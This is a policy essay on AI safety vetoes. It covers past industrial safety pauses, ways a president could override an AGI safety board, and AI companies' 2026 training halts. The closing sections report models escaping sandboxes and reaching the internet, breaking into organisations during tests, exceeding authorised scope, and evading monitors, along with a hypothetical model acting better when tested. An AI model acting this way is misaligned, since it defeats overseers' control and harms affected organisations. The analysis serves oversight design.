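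Starting work then became much harder than stopping it. In *Responses Regarding Criticality Safety Controls At Los Alamos National Laboratory*, Held (2013) wrote to the advisory Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board that the pause would last until the NNSA was "fully satisfied". Before a senior manager could release a procedure, the laboratory had to check it, confirm that it worked as written, correct the labels and signs, and retrain the workers. Work with large amounts of plutonium or with plutonium solutions also needed an independent check.

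About 300 operations had to go through this process. The laboratory gave priority to important, low-risk work, and in November McMillan let a deputy release some tasks involving up to 520 grams of material. The National Nuclear Security Administration (2013) reported that progress depended mostly on how much the few safety analysts could do. The shortage of analysts, which had made the plant dangerous, was now also keeping it closed, so the laboratory borrowed analysts from other sites and brought back retired ones to train newcomers.

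The length of the pause depends on what counts as a restart. The Exchange Monitor's *PF-4 in Full Operation at LANL* reports that the NNSA announced a return to full operations in autumn 2016, just over three years after the order, although 18 more readiness activities remained for the next two years. In June 2017 the Center for Public Integrity wrote that the plant had completed only practice runs of its most important work.

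The pause set back the weapons programme. Los Alamos missed 29 planned tests of plutonium cores. The National Nuclear Security Administration's *Los Alamos National Laboratory Fiscal Year 2016 Performance Evaluation Report* (2016) says that when the laboratory finally tried one, a set-up mistake destroyed the core without producing a result, and that it failed to complete another. The plant also couldn't support goals that Congress had set for disposing of nuclear material in 2015, the Los Alamos Field Office (2015) reported. The laboratory estimated in 2013 that an idle facility cost more than $1 million a day in lost productivity. Three years at that rate would total over $1 billion, but this overstates the loss because work returned in stages. Los Alamos had made no new cores for the arsenal since 2011, so the pause did not end core production.

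The riskiest work at Los Alamos stayed shut down for years despite pressure to restart. In 2014, Energy Secretary Ernest Moniz flew there to tell managers that restarting was "a very high priority". Outside experts found a "production focus" in the laboratory's safety culture, and workers told the Center for Public Integrity that deadlines often affected bonuses.

Los Alamos should have stopped work at the plant well before the 2013 order. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Follow-up on Nuclear Safety* (2015) reports that a 2005 review had already identified criticality problems. The laboratory paused the plant in 2007 and confirmed its limits before restarting each operation, but then left many of the supporting documents out of date. Two weeks after the 2013 order, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (2013) told the Energy Department that some of the faults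 were long-standing and pointed to flaws in federal oversight. The long pause did not fix the problems permanently. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board's *LANL Nuclear Criticality Safety Program* later found slow progress, no firm milestones and still too few specialists.

### Which features went with a refusal that held?

The table compares the cases on the conditions people most often suggest for an effective safety veto. The Los Alamos row describes the plant after McMillan stopped it.

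| Case | Who had to prove their point | Safety staff's money | Technical competence | Recent disaster | Physical standard | Did work stop or wait? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challenger | Engineers who wanted a delay | From the centres they checked | Strong engineers; final decision-makers uninformed | None for 19 years | No agreed temperature limit for the seals | No |
| Columbia | Engineers who feared damage | Largely from the programme | Engineers lacked images; managers relied on weak analysis | 17 years earlier | No foam strikes, though programme tolerated them | No |
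| SUBSAFE | Shipyard that wanted a certificate | Separate offices; budgets unclear | Warranted specialists | Thresher | Pressure tests and weld records | Usually, with lapses by the 1980s |
| Nimrod | Project team, in theory | Project team also ran the budget | Poor analysis and checking | None from this fault | Keep fuel away from hot ducts | No |
| Los Alamos | Laboratory that wanted to restart | Contractor's budget; federal experts paid separately | Far too few analysts at first | None, but several violations | Limits on plutonium mass | Yes, after eight years of warnings |

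Who bore the burden of proof fits the results best. In both shuttle cases, work continued unless engineers could prove it was dangerous, while in the two cases where refusals held, work waited until somebody could show it was safe. Los Alamos is especially informative because the burden shifted there while most of the people and the evidence stayed the same. For eight years, critics had to show that the plant's problems justified closing it. The day after it closed, the laboratory had to show that each procedure was good enough to resume, and even Moniz could not make that happen quickly.

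A physical standard also helped, but only when somebody independent enforced it. An inspector can weigh plutonium or pressure-test a pipe, and a manager who disagrees has to dispute the measurement. Columbia's managers, however, had a clear rule against foam strikes and got used to breaking it, and Nimrod's reviewers missed the easily recognisable danger of fuel near a hot duct.

Competence is necessary, as Nimrod shows, but Thiokol had some of the best-qualified people in the country working on its seals, and they were still overruled. They also needed a route to the officials who gave the final approval. The federal experts at Los Alamos had such a route, but a phone call from Miller's office ended it.

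How much separate funding matters is less clear. The Columbia investigators thought it essential, and safety staff clearly did badly when the programme paid them. But Sullivan described separate offices without saying where their budgets came from, and the Los Alamos contractor paid its own analysts throughout the pause. Funding probably matters most before anyone refuses anything, because it determines whether there are enough specialists to notice a problem.

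A recent disaster makes people willing to accept strict rules, but that willingness fades. NASA lost Columbia 17 years after Challenger, and the Navy found complacency in SUBSAFE about two decades after Thresher. Encouragingly, Los Alamos stopped without a fatal accident to prompt it, but it was the only one of the five to do so. A total of 150 people died on Thresher, Columbia and Nimrod before the Navy, NASA and the British government set up their stronger checks. An AGI project could not count on its first accident being small enough to learn from.

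Five chosen cases can't show how often vetoes work. Accidents get official inquiries, while a manager who quietly agrees to a two-week delay leaves little record, so successful refusals are probably more common than this list suggests. Many bad decisions may also have gone unnoticed because they never led to an accident. With so few cases, we can't separate the effects of the five conditions, since SUBSAFE had nearly all of them at once. Investigators also knew how each accident ended, which makes the warnings look clearer than they did at the time.

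The hazards were also much better understood than those of AGI. Physicists can calculate when plutonium will start a chain reaction, and engineers had known for decades what water pressure does to a bad weld. A safety board for an AGI project could copy SUBSAFE's requirement for signed records, but it has no equivalent of a pressure test for checking whether a model is safe.

The largest difference is how much is lost by waiting. Moniz and Richard Garwin, a physicist who had long advised the government on nuclear weapons, said that the old plutonium cores would still work, so the United States kept its deterrent while PF-4 stood idle. No rival would have gained a decisive advantage if Challenger had launched a week late. SUBSAFE came closest to a race because the Soviet Union was also building nuclear submarines, but the Navy could keep most of its fleet at sea by ordering it to stay in shallower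 water.

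## Could a president or an emergency override a safety veto?

Hastings-Woodhouse would let the president order a halt at any time and let the safety board decide whether to resume. She sets no rule for a president who wants to go ahead after the board has refused. Congress could write one into the statute, such as a ban on starting any large training run without the board's approval, whoever orders it. But the president would still nominate the board's members, command the armed forces and control what stays secret, and any of those powers might be enough to get around a refusal.

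Suppose the project proposes a training run eight times larger than its last. Approval requires four votes from the five-member board, but only three members vote yes. The other two vote no because the current model behaves better when it recognises a test and nobody can explain why. The same week, intelligence analysts estimate that China is only three months behind, and the president decides that the run must start.

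### Dismissing the members who voted no

Until 2026 Congress could probably have protected the two dissenters' jobs. In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the Supreme Court ruled that President Roosevelt could dismiss a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices competition and consumer fraud, only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", the causes listed in the statute. The Court reasoned that the commission's work was more like a legislature's or a court's than the executive's. Congress gave similar protection to the members of dozens of other boards.

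Starting in January 2025, President Trump dismissed dozens of officials who had for-cause removal protections, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). In June 2025 he fired Christopher Hanson from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the agency whose powers Hastings-Woodhouse treats as the closest model for her board. He had already fired Rebecca Slaughter from the FTC, telling her only that her service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, and she sued.

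On 29 June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the US Supreme Court ruled six to three for the president and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives the executive power to the president alone and that officers who use it act on the president's behalf, so the president must be able to dismiss them at will. He wrote that the FTC clearly uses executive power because it makes binding rules, decides cases itself and takes companies to court.

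The decision directly covers only the FTC, but the Congressional Research Service considers similar protections elsewhere to be on "precarious legal footing". On the same day, the Court stopped Trump from removing Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026) describes a narrow ruling that the administration had not let her argue her case. The Congressional Research Service adds that the Court upheld the governors' protection because of the Federal Reserve's "distinct historical tradition", which goes back to the national banks of the early republic and which an AGI board would lack.

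Roberts left some room for bodies that don't execute the law. He cited an earlier case that contrasted enforcement with powers "of an investigative and informative nature", which may count as help for Congress. Congress might be able to protect members of a body from removal if it only investigates an AGI project and reports on it. A board that could refuse a training run would be much harder to protect. Its lawyers could argue that it gave orders only to the government's own staff, whereas the FTC acts against private companies, but that argument would probably fail because running a defence project looks even more like the president's job than policing business does.

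Congress might try to avoid the problem by making the board's members "inferior officers", who work under a more senior official and don't need the Senate's approval. *Slaughter* did not settle whether a president can dismiss them directly. But in *United States v. Arthrex* (2021) the Court ruled that inferior officers generally cannot make final decisions for the executive branch that no superior may review. So even if the president could not dismiss the members, the board might lose its veto, because a superior such as the Energy Secretary would have to be able to reverse its decisions.

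However, firing the two dissenters would not by itself allow the run to start. When the Court finds a removal rule unconstitutional, it usually strikes down that rule and leaves the rest of the statute in force. If the law still required four votes from five seats, the three remaining members could not approve anything. The president would need at least one new member willing to vote yes, and the Senate would have to confirm that person. The Congressional Research Service lists quorums, supermajorities and Senate confirmation among the tools Congress can still use after *Slaughter*.

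A president might avoid Senate confirmation by naming an acting member. The Vacancies Act of 1998 allows temporary appointments to many senior posts. It excludes members of boards that run independent agencies, but that exclusion might not cover a board inside the Energy Department, so the project's statute should explicitly forbid acting members. Recess appointments are less of a danger, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2014 that a Senate recess of under ten days is normally too short to allow them, and the Senate can hold brief sessions to prevent longer recesses.

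A friendly Senate could still confirm a replacement within days. The three members who voted yes would also have seen that voting no can lead to removal. Leaving seats empty would help this president only if the law let the project proceed whenever the board did not object.

### Emergencies and war powers

Declaring a national emergency under the National Emergencies Act of 1976 does not give the president a general power to suspend laws. It activates powers that Congress has put in other statutes. There are more than 100 of these powers, and the president has to name the ones in use. An emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it. Congress can vote to end it sooner, but the president can veto that decision, as Trump did in 2019 when Congress tried to end his emergency at the Mexican border.

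None of those statutes mentions an AI safety board, since no such board exists. One comes fairly close to being useful for overriding a veto. It lets the Secretary of Defense carry out military construction "without regard to any other provision of law" in an emergency that requires the armed forces. The Pentagon might use this to build a data centre quickly, but training a model is not construction. Courts sometimes enforce such limits. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that a 1977 emergency-powers law did not let Trump impose tariffs.

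Similarly, a president could use the Defense Production Act to make a company put the training run ahead of its other work, but the Act doesn't repeal a separate law that forbids the run. An order under the Act would still make the company more likely to cooperate, because the Act protects companies from damages and penalties for complying, even if a court later finds the order invalid.

The president could also claim that his power as commander in chief lets him develop a weapon the country needs, whatever a statute says. President Truman made a similar claim in 1952, when he seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled against him within two months. In an opinion that judges still rely on, Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a president's power is "at its lowest ebb" when he acts against the will of Congress. A statute that plainly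 forbade the run would put the president in that position.

But the steel companies knew about the seizure immediately and had an obvious right to sue. After the September 2001 attacks, President George W. Bush secretly authorised the National Security Agency to intercept some communications without the court orders that Congress required, and the public didn't learn of it for more than four years. An AGI project could complete a three-month training run before anyone outside found out. Even after outsiders found out, it might be hard to find someone who could sue, because courts rarely hear cases from individual legislators who say a president has ignored their laws. The government could also ask a judge to exclude secret evidence, and even if the board won its case, the ruling might come long after the model was finished.

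### Waivers in real military AI rules

A waiver avoids all these problems because the rule itself allows the exception. The US government has already written waivers into its rules for military AI.

In October 2024 the Biden administration published a framework for AI in national security, alongside a presidential memorandum. It required agencies to take measures such as testing and risk assessment for uses that could seriously affect people's rights or safety. An agency's chief AI officer could waive these measures for a particular system by explaining in writing why following them would increase the overall risk, seriously damage national security or create an "unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer had to track the waivers and report them to superiors.

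The impediment test would be far too loose for an AGI project, because any refusal to start a training run impedes the project's main operation. The hypothetical president could therefore meet the test on the day of the vote. In addition, the officer who decides would work for the agency that wants to proceed.

The framework's status has been uncertain since January 2025, when Trump revoked the executive order that called for the memorandum and told officials to review the policies made under it. Revoking an order does not automatically cancel a separate memorandum. But no law requires the framework, so a president can withdraw it at any time.

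In the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth treats military AI as a race and sets up a body to remove obstacles to it, with authority to waive requirements that are not in statute. The strategy lists testing and certification among the possible obstacles. It also tells the department to accept that moving too slowly is a greater risk than imperfect alignment. Under a strategy like this, officials could waive a safety gate that existed only in a Pentagon directive without consulting anyone outside the department, but they could not waive one that Congress had written into law.

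An act can contain a sweeping waiver too. A 2005 law lets the Secretary of Homeland Security waive any legal requirement that he thinks would delay barriers at the border, and courts may hear only constitutional objections. Some legislators would probably want a similar clause in an AGI safety law in case of war. Leaving it out would be safer, but if the law's sponsors had to include one, they could limit it to steps that the project could undo, such as a small trial on an isolated network.

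### Moving the work, hiding the refusal or starving the board

If the law covered only "the Energy Department's AGI project", the president could have the Pentagon train the model. The Pentagon could start a second project with its own money, or pay the Energy Department for the use of its staff and computers, which the Economy Act of 1932 generally allows. Neither option would require transferring the Energy Department's legal duties, which the president cannot freely do because Congress let the president's general authority to reorganise agencies expire in 1984. To prevent this workaround, the law should extend the board's authority to any federal agency or contractor that trains a model using more than a given amount of computing power.

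Classifying the board's finding would leave the refusal legally in force but let the president control who heard about it. The Supreme Court wrote in 1988 that the president's authority over national security secrets comes mainly from the Constitution, so Congress might struggle to take it away. President Obama's 2009 order on classification prohibited officials from using secrecy to hide lawbreaking or prevent embarrassment, but officials mostly enforce this rule on themselves. For the most secret Pentagon programmes, the law lets the Secretary of Defense skip the normal reports and brief only the chair and the senior opposition member of each of the four defence committees. Those eight people could not discuss what they heard with their colleagues.

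Cutting the board's budget takes longer. Under the Impoundment Control Act of 1974, a president who doesn't want to spend money Congress has approved must ask Congress to cancel it, and may withhold it for 45 days while Congress decides. In August 2025, Trump asked to cancel $4.9 billion of foreign aid so late in the fiscal year that the money would expire before the 45 days were up. The Supreme Court let the administration keep withholding about $4 billion of it while a lawsuit over the money continued.

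Congress could fund the board outside the annual budget, as it did with the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which draws its money from the Federal Reserve. The Supreme Court upheld that arrangement in 2024. But such funding would do little to protect the board if the president could choose who collects it. In February 2025, the bureau's new acting director told the Federal Reserve that he would not take the next instalment.

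Cutting the board's resources would not turn its refusal into approval. If the project needed four votes, it would still need them after the board lost its engineers. But new members could then approve the run without anyone working for the board having checked the evidence.

### What happened when a contractor refused

In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, fought over a narrower kind of refusal. Anthropic had a $200 million Pentagon contract and was the first frontier AI company to put its models on the government's classified networks, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. Anthropic says in court papers, described in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, that the Pentagon began using Claude in March 2025 under a usage policy written for government. Six months later the Pentagon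 demanded permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it gave up every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

The January 2026 strategy turned that demand into a general policy by ordering officials to put "any lawful use" terms in the department's AI contracts. Anthropic still refused. On 27 February Trump and Hegseth announced on social media that they would remove the company from the federal supply chain. Press reports that week said Hegseth had also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to comply. On 3 March he formally determined that Claude was a "significant supply chain risk" and that no milder measure was reasonably available. The department then ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in work for the department.

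Anthropic challenged the decision in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two different laws. In August a federal judge in California ruled for the company. The law at issue there concerns sabotage or subversion by "an adversary", and the judge found that it did not cover a supplier that openly enforced the limits in its contract. The judge also found that the department had violated the company's right to free speech.

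The second law covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld Hegseth's use of that law by two votes to one. The majority decided that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counted as manipulation. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges had "no reason to doubt" the company's good intentions, but thought that whether the law applied depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The ruling does not ban the company from working with the rest of the federal government.

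On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing, if necessary before the full court. It argues that the majority turned a law about hostile foreigners into one that could reach any government contractor. The government asked the court to refuse on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the full court would probably take the case, since it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. The September ruling stands unless the full court takes the case.

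The dispute was about how the Pentagon could use a finished model, and Anthropic had no legal authority over the government. A safety board with statutory powers would be in a much stronger position. But for projects that rely on contractors, the ruling apparently means that if a company trained its model to refuse a task the company considered unsafe, the Pentagon could treat that refusal as a threat to the supply chain.

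The government had originally wanted Claude to do work that Anthropic had ruled out. It could remove Anthropic, but that did not make Claude do the work. If an AGI project depended on a single company for its best model, removing that company would stop the project just as the board's veto would. The president would then have a strong reason to compel the company to cooperate instead, or to take over the model and have someone else retrain it.

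### Defences that expose an override, and defences that block one

People who design safety boards often suggest that an override should require written reasons, notice to Congress, a waiting period or a second signature. Forethought also proposes physical controls. These measures differ greatly in how much they would constrain a president who had already decided to go ahead.

| Defence | Effect on an override | Likely way past it |
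|---|---|---|
| Written reasons | Exposes it | Repeat the wording of the statute, or classify the reasons |
| Notice to Congress | Exposes it | Tell very few members, or tell them late |
| Waiting period | Delays it | Declare an exception for emergencies |
| Second signature | May deter or delay it | Replace the person who has to sign |
| New act of Congress | Blocks it legally | Proceed in secret |
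| Shared kill switches | Block part of the computing | Seize the sites on home soil |
| Split model weights | Block use of a stored model | Keep an unlocked copy |

Written reasons take little effort and establish who is responsible. If the president had to sign personally, an aide could not quietly approve the run. But the Anthropic case suggests that written reasons would be a weak obstacle. Hegseth had to make written findings, and he made them four days after he and Trump had announced the outcome.

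Anthropic also complains that Hegseth violated its right to be notified and to reply before he decided. According to the company's petition, the majority found this harmless because the missing steps "would not have affected" the decision. A court could say the same about a president who ignored the procedure for overriding a safety board, since he too would already have made up his mind. The board's statute should therefore state that an override without the required steps has no legal effect.

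Automatic notice to Congress has failed before. In January 1986 President Reagan signed a secret order for arms sales to Iran and told the CIA's director not to inform Congress. Congress learned of the sales that November from press reports, which began in a Lebanese magazine. It later tightened the law on covert operations, but a president may still limit the first notice to eight congressional leaders in extraordinary circumstances. It would be safer for an AGI board to send the notice itself. Its members could send the same message to the relevant committees after every refusal, before anyone knew whether the president would object.

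Making the president wait 30 days would give those committees time to hold closed hearings, hear the two dissenters explain their votes, and act, but it would also use up a third of a three-month lead. The president would certainly ask for an emergency exception, and presidents tend to use such exceptions. American law normally gives Congress up to 30 days to review large arms sales, but in May 2019 the Trump administration declared an emergency and approved about $8 billion of sales to Saudi Arabia and other countries without waiting. The Senate voted against all 22 sales, but only three of its resolutions also passed the House, and Trump vetoed those three.

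A president can also ignore a waiting period with little consequence if the courts cannot undo the result. In September 2025 a federal judge found that Trump had broken the law that January by dismissing inspectors general without giving Congress 30 days' notice. But she declined to reinstate them, because he could give notice and dismiss them again a month later. A training run started before a waiting period ended would be even harder to remedy, because a judge can't erase what the project's staff have learned from the model.

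Requiring a second signature, such as the Energy Secretary's, is a weak check if the president can replace the signer. A legal check on Bush's surveillance programme nearly failed for the same reason in March 2004. James Comey, the acting attorney general, refused to certify that the programme was lawful, so Bush renewed it with the White House lawyer's signature instead. Comey, the director of the FBI and several others then prepared to resign. Bush agreed to change the programme, apparently to avoid a public scandal. Senior staff on an AGI project could also threaten to resign, and the threat would work best if people outside the project could learn why they had left.

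A judge's signature would be harder to replace, since a president can't dismiss a federal judge. But a judge would know little about AI and might only be able to check that officials had followed the procedure. Congress can't hold the second signature through one committee, because the Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that Congress must act through both houses and send its decision to the president. Congress can instead forbid the run unless it passes a new act to allow it. If Congress passed no such act, the president would have nothing to veto, and the project would lawfully remain stopped until both houses agreed.

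Forethought's physical checks are meant for an international project, mainly to prevent the United States from taking full control of the data centres once they have produced AGI. Half of the computing would be in the United States and the rest in the other founding countries. Leaders of all the founding countries would have access to kill switches for the data centres. The project would also encrypt the weights and give each founder a part, so that nobody could unlock them without two-thirds of the founders (six out of nine, for example).

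Forethought doesn't specify a method, but a standard one from cryptography, called secret sharing, would fit. The project would encrypt the weights with a key, a very large number, and hide the key in a random polynomial of degree five:

f(x) = key + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³ + a₄x⁴ + a₅x⁵

The arithmetic uses a finite number system, and each founder receives the value of f at a different point. Six points determine the polynomial, so any six founders can calculate f(0), which is the key. Five founders together learn nothing about the key, because every possible key still fits their points. The United States would have 52 per cent of the votes but only one of the nine shares, so an American president could not open the file alone.

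This protects a model in storage. To run the model or train it further, the project has to decrypt the weights, and whoever controls the building may be able to copy them while the chips are using them. During the original training run, the weights exist in usable form for months before anyone encrypts the finished model. The scheme would need hardware that prevents copying, and Forethought proposes it only "if technically feasible".

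The kill switches have a similar weakness. American soldiers could enter a data centre in Texas and disconnect the switch. The other founders could then shut down their own half of the computing, so a three-month training run would take about six months. That delay would matter to a president worried about a rival. Once training has finished, the switches matter less, because running a model takes far less computing power than training it.

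Remote switches would also be hard to combine with Hastings-Woodhouse's rule that the data centre must be cut off from outside networks. The other eight founders would need their own duty officers on the site, or a separate line that carried only the stop signal. If any founder could use the switch alone, one nervous or hostile government could stop the project, but requiring several to agree would make the switch slower in an emergency.

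Physical checks divide control among governments but don't protect a safety board. If six founders wanted to proceed, they could unlock the weights whatever the technical experts had decided. An American project could instead give each board member a share of the key and require four shares to load a model. But the members would work for the executive branch, which could order them to hand over their shares, and the president could have engineers remove the lock. American nuclear weapons have locks that stop officers from using them without authorisation, but those locks were never designed to stop the president.

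### Should a president be able to override the board at all?

The case for an override starts with accountability. "The diffusion of power carries with it a diffusion of accountability," Roberts wrote in the *Slaughter* decision, quoting an earlier case. If the president decides, voters know whom to blame. The two experts who stopped the run are unelected, and they could block a national project indefinitely over a risk that most of their colleagues considered acceptable. The president may also know things the board doesn't, such as how close China is. The board is supposed to judge technical safety, and it has no mandate to decide whether a danger from the model is worse than losing to a rival.

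Roberts also argued that a body independent of the president is still subject to politics and often becomes more dependent on Congress. That could easily happen to an AI safety board. A few senators with data centres in their states might press it to approve a run, and the president would be unable to protect the board.

The best reply is that Congress is elected too. If both houses pass a law requiring the board's approval for the run, and a president signs it, the board's veto carries out a democratic decision. A later president who dislikes the law can ask Congress to change it. Three justices dissented in *Slaughter*, arguing that history did not clearly give the president unlimited power to dismiss officials and that Congress had relied on independent agencies for more than a century.

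Accountability to voters also works poorly for this decision. Voters can't punish a president for a secret override, and a second-term president will never face them again. An election comes too late if the harm is irreversible. Roberts's argument is much stronger for the FTC, where a bad rule on gasoline sales can last four years and then be repealed.

The president's better information is a good reason to let the board see the intelligence, and perhaps to let the president ask for a second vote, but it is a weaker reason to let the president decide alone. If the report on China is convincing, it should persuade some of the legislators cleared to read it. If it isn't, the project would be taking a serious risk on the word of officials who want the run to go ahead, much as the Manhattan Project took risks based on wrong estimates of German progress.

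A reasonable compromise would be to let the president override the board on steps that the project can reverse, with reasons and notice given the same day, and to require a new act of Congress for steps it can't. The eightfold training run would need such an act, because a model that size might escape or teach the project something it can't unlearn. Congress could promise to vote in closed session within ten days, but several hundred legislators would then have to be told that the project had found a serious danger, and some of them would probably leak it.

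## What have AI companies' own gates and pauses shown?

No government has yet set up an AI safety board, so there are no cases of one being overridden. The closest evidence comes from AI companies, which wrote rules for stopping their own work and then stopped parts of it several times in 2026.

Most leading developers have published safety frameworks with a similar structure. The company names a dangerous ability, explains how it would recognise a model with that ability, lists the safeguards the model would need, and promises to hold it back until those safeguards are ready. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model at the "High" level needs safeguards before release. A model at the "Critical" level also needs them during development, because the company's own experiments could do serious harm. A model is Critical in cybersecurity, roughly, if it can find and exploit unknown flaws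 in many well-defended systems without human help.

Hastings-Woodhouse's checkpoints work much like the companies' gates, but Congress would write her board's powers into law. A company, by contrast, sets its own thresholds, judges its own test results, and can rewrite its framework at any time.

### A promise that depends on competitors

In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause training if a model's capabilities outgrew the company's ability to control it. It withdrew that promise in February 2026, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) notes. Under the new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promises to delay a model only if its leaders think both that the risk of catastrophe is significant and that they have a significant lead over competitors.

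Anthropic reasoned that if one developer paused to put safety measures in place while others continued without them, the least careful companies would set the pace of development and the world could end up less safe. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* magazine that stopping would not have helped anyone. The company replaced the old pledge with a promise to publish safety goals and regular reports on its models' risks.

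The argument is reasonable, but the condition removes the promise in a close race, when a company is most tempted to skip a safeguard. The condition also depends on two judgements Anthropic makes about itself. An executive two months ahead of a rival could honestly call that lead significant or insignificant.

Chris Painter of METR saw a draft of the policy and liked its emphasis on public reporting. But he told *Time* that without a fixed threshold, danger might increase gradually without ever setting off an alarm.

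Anthropic's chief executive still says the company would stop if it ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi replies that Amodei does not explain why he expects Anthropic to notice in time. A fixed threshold is meant to help with this problem, because the company chooses which test result it will act on before its leaders have a reason to explain that result away.

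Other companies have similar clauses. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework lets the company relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind wrote in its 2025 framework that whether it adopted the rules might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Meta promised the same year to stop developing a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack, a promise that would no longer apply once a competitor's model could enable the same attack.

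OpenAI's clause is somewhat harder to abuse than Anthropic's because it depends on a release that outsiders can see, while Anthropic's depends on a private estimate of who is ahead.

### The halts of 2026

The table lists the main halts that the two companies announced or the press reported in 2026. RL stands for reinforcement learning.

| What stopped | Who decided, and why | How long | What ended it |
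|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's external cyber evaluations and riskier RL environments (summer) | Anthropic's managers, after Claude models broke into three real organisations during tests | Several weeks for the RL environments | Anthropic's own decision |
| OpenAI's RL training on models meant for release (August) | OpenAI's managers, after the Hugging Face attack and signs that Astra might be Critical | Two weeks | Stronger research environments and wider monitoring |
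| OpenAI's largest planned RL run (August) | OpenAI's managers, for the same reasons | Until 28 August | Smaller training runs and tests |
| Training and testing of OpenAI's most capable models (September) | OpenAI's managers, after a research model reached the internet | 11 days | Attacks by teams of AI agents, followed by repairs |
| Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra (planned for October) | OpenAI's managers, after tests in which it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope | Shelved | No announced restart; OpenAI had a later model, GPT-6.2, by November |
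| Pre-training of Anthropic's next frontier model (November) | Anthropic's managers, as a precaution | At least six weeks, to January | Managers must first be satisfied with progress on safety and security |

OpenAI's August pause is the closest a company gate has come to working as written. In a 7 August statement reproduced by Rep. Lieu's office, the company said it "cannot rule out Critical capability level" for Astra, an unreleased model. It slowed work on the model. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the framework had committed OpenAI to pausing at that threshold, and that the company had never before paused any development over safety. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that many research jobs involving Astra or cyber skills were still on hold on 18 August because they did not meet a tougher security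 standard.

OpenAI acted before it was sure that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. This put the burden of proof on the people who wanted to continue, as the US Navy does with its submarines. But the April 2025 framework had left the safeguards for a Critical model to be specified later, so OpenAI had to decide what would count as a pass while the model was on hold.

On 1 September OpenAI formally classed Astra as Critical. Two days later, 27 days after the first warning, it began releasing Astra to selected customers with its most dangerous cyber abilities restricted. OpenAI had not announced a release date, so it is unclear how much of that time the gate added.

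It's also hard to separate the framework's effect from that of the Hugging Face attack three weeks earlier. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", but its blog post, *Pacing model development*, names that attack and the evidence about Astra as the two developments behind the added urgency. OpenAI's framework might have worked just as well without a recent embarrassment, but nobody has seen it tested under those conditions.

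The federal government had no part in the decision. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed the administration" of its plan to delay the model.

### How OpenAI decided it was safe to restart

The September pause was broader and shorter. It began after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and it covered training and testing of the company's most capable models. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October but did not announce this until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). For those three weeks, anyone relying on public statements would have thought training was still paused.

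Before the restart, OpenAI told teams of AI agents to try to break out of their research environments. According to the company's account, quoted in the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in how OpenAI had set up its own services, and used these to escape their sandboxes, move between systems and reach the live internet. They also found ways to send messages between supposedly isolated environments. OpenAI fixed the flaws and tightened its network restrictions.

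This was a serious test, and it found flaws that a review of documents would have missed, including one in Brotli, a compression tool that much popular web software uses. But OpenAI concluded only that it had found no easy way for agents to reach the internet without its monitors noticing. A model might still find a difficult route, or an easy one that the monitors would detect only after the model had got out.

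OpenAI also chose the test, ran it and decided the result was good enough. Under Hastings-Woodhouse's plan, the board would have judged the evidence, but outsiders had a much smaller role in this case. METR and Redwood Research reported on 22 October that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system. One would have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the two groups that it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but the groups had not verified the patches when they published their report, three weeks after training resumed.

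Even so, OpenAI made the repairs, and it could have continued with fewer. In an essay of 30 November, it says that the pause had a "real competitive cost", which it does not quantify, and that it paused without knowing whether other laboratories followed comparable standards. An 11-day halt would add about 12 per cent to a three-month training run, a delay that a leading developer can probably absorb.

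### Anthropic's delay without an incident

In a November essay, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of pre-training for its next frontier model from November to January. Rojas (2026) writes in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that he wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment. The company is moving more than 100 technical staff to this work, some from the teams that make models more capable. It has also fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*.

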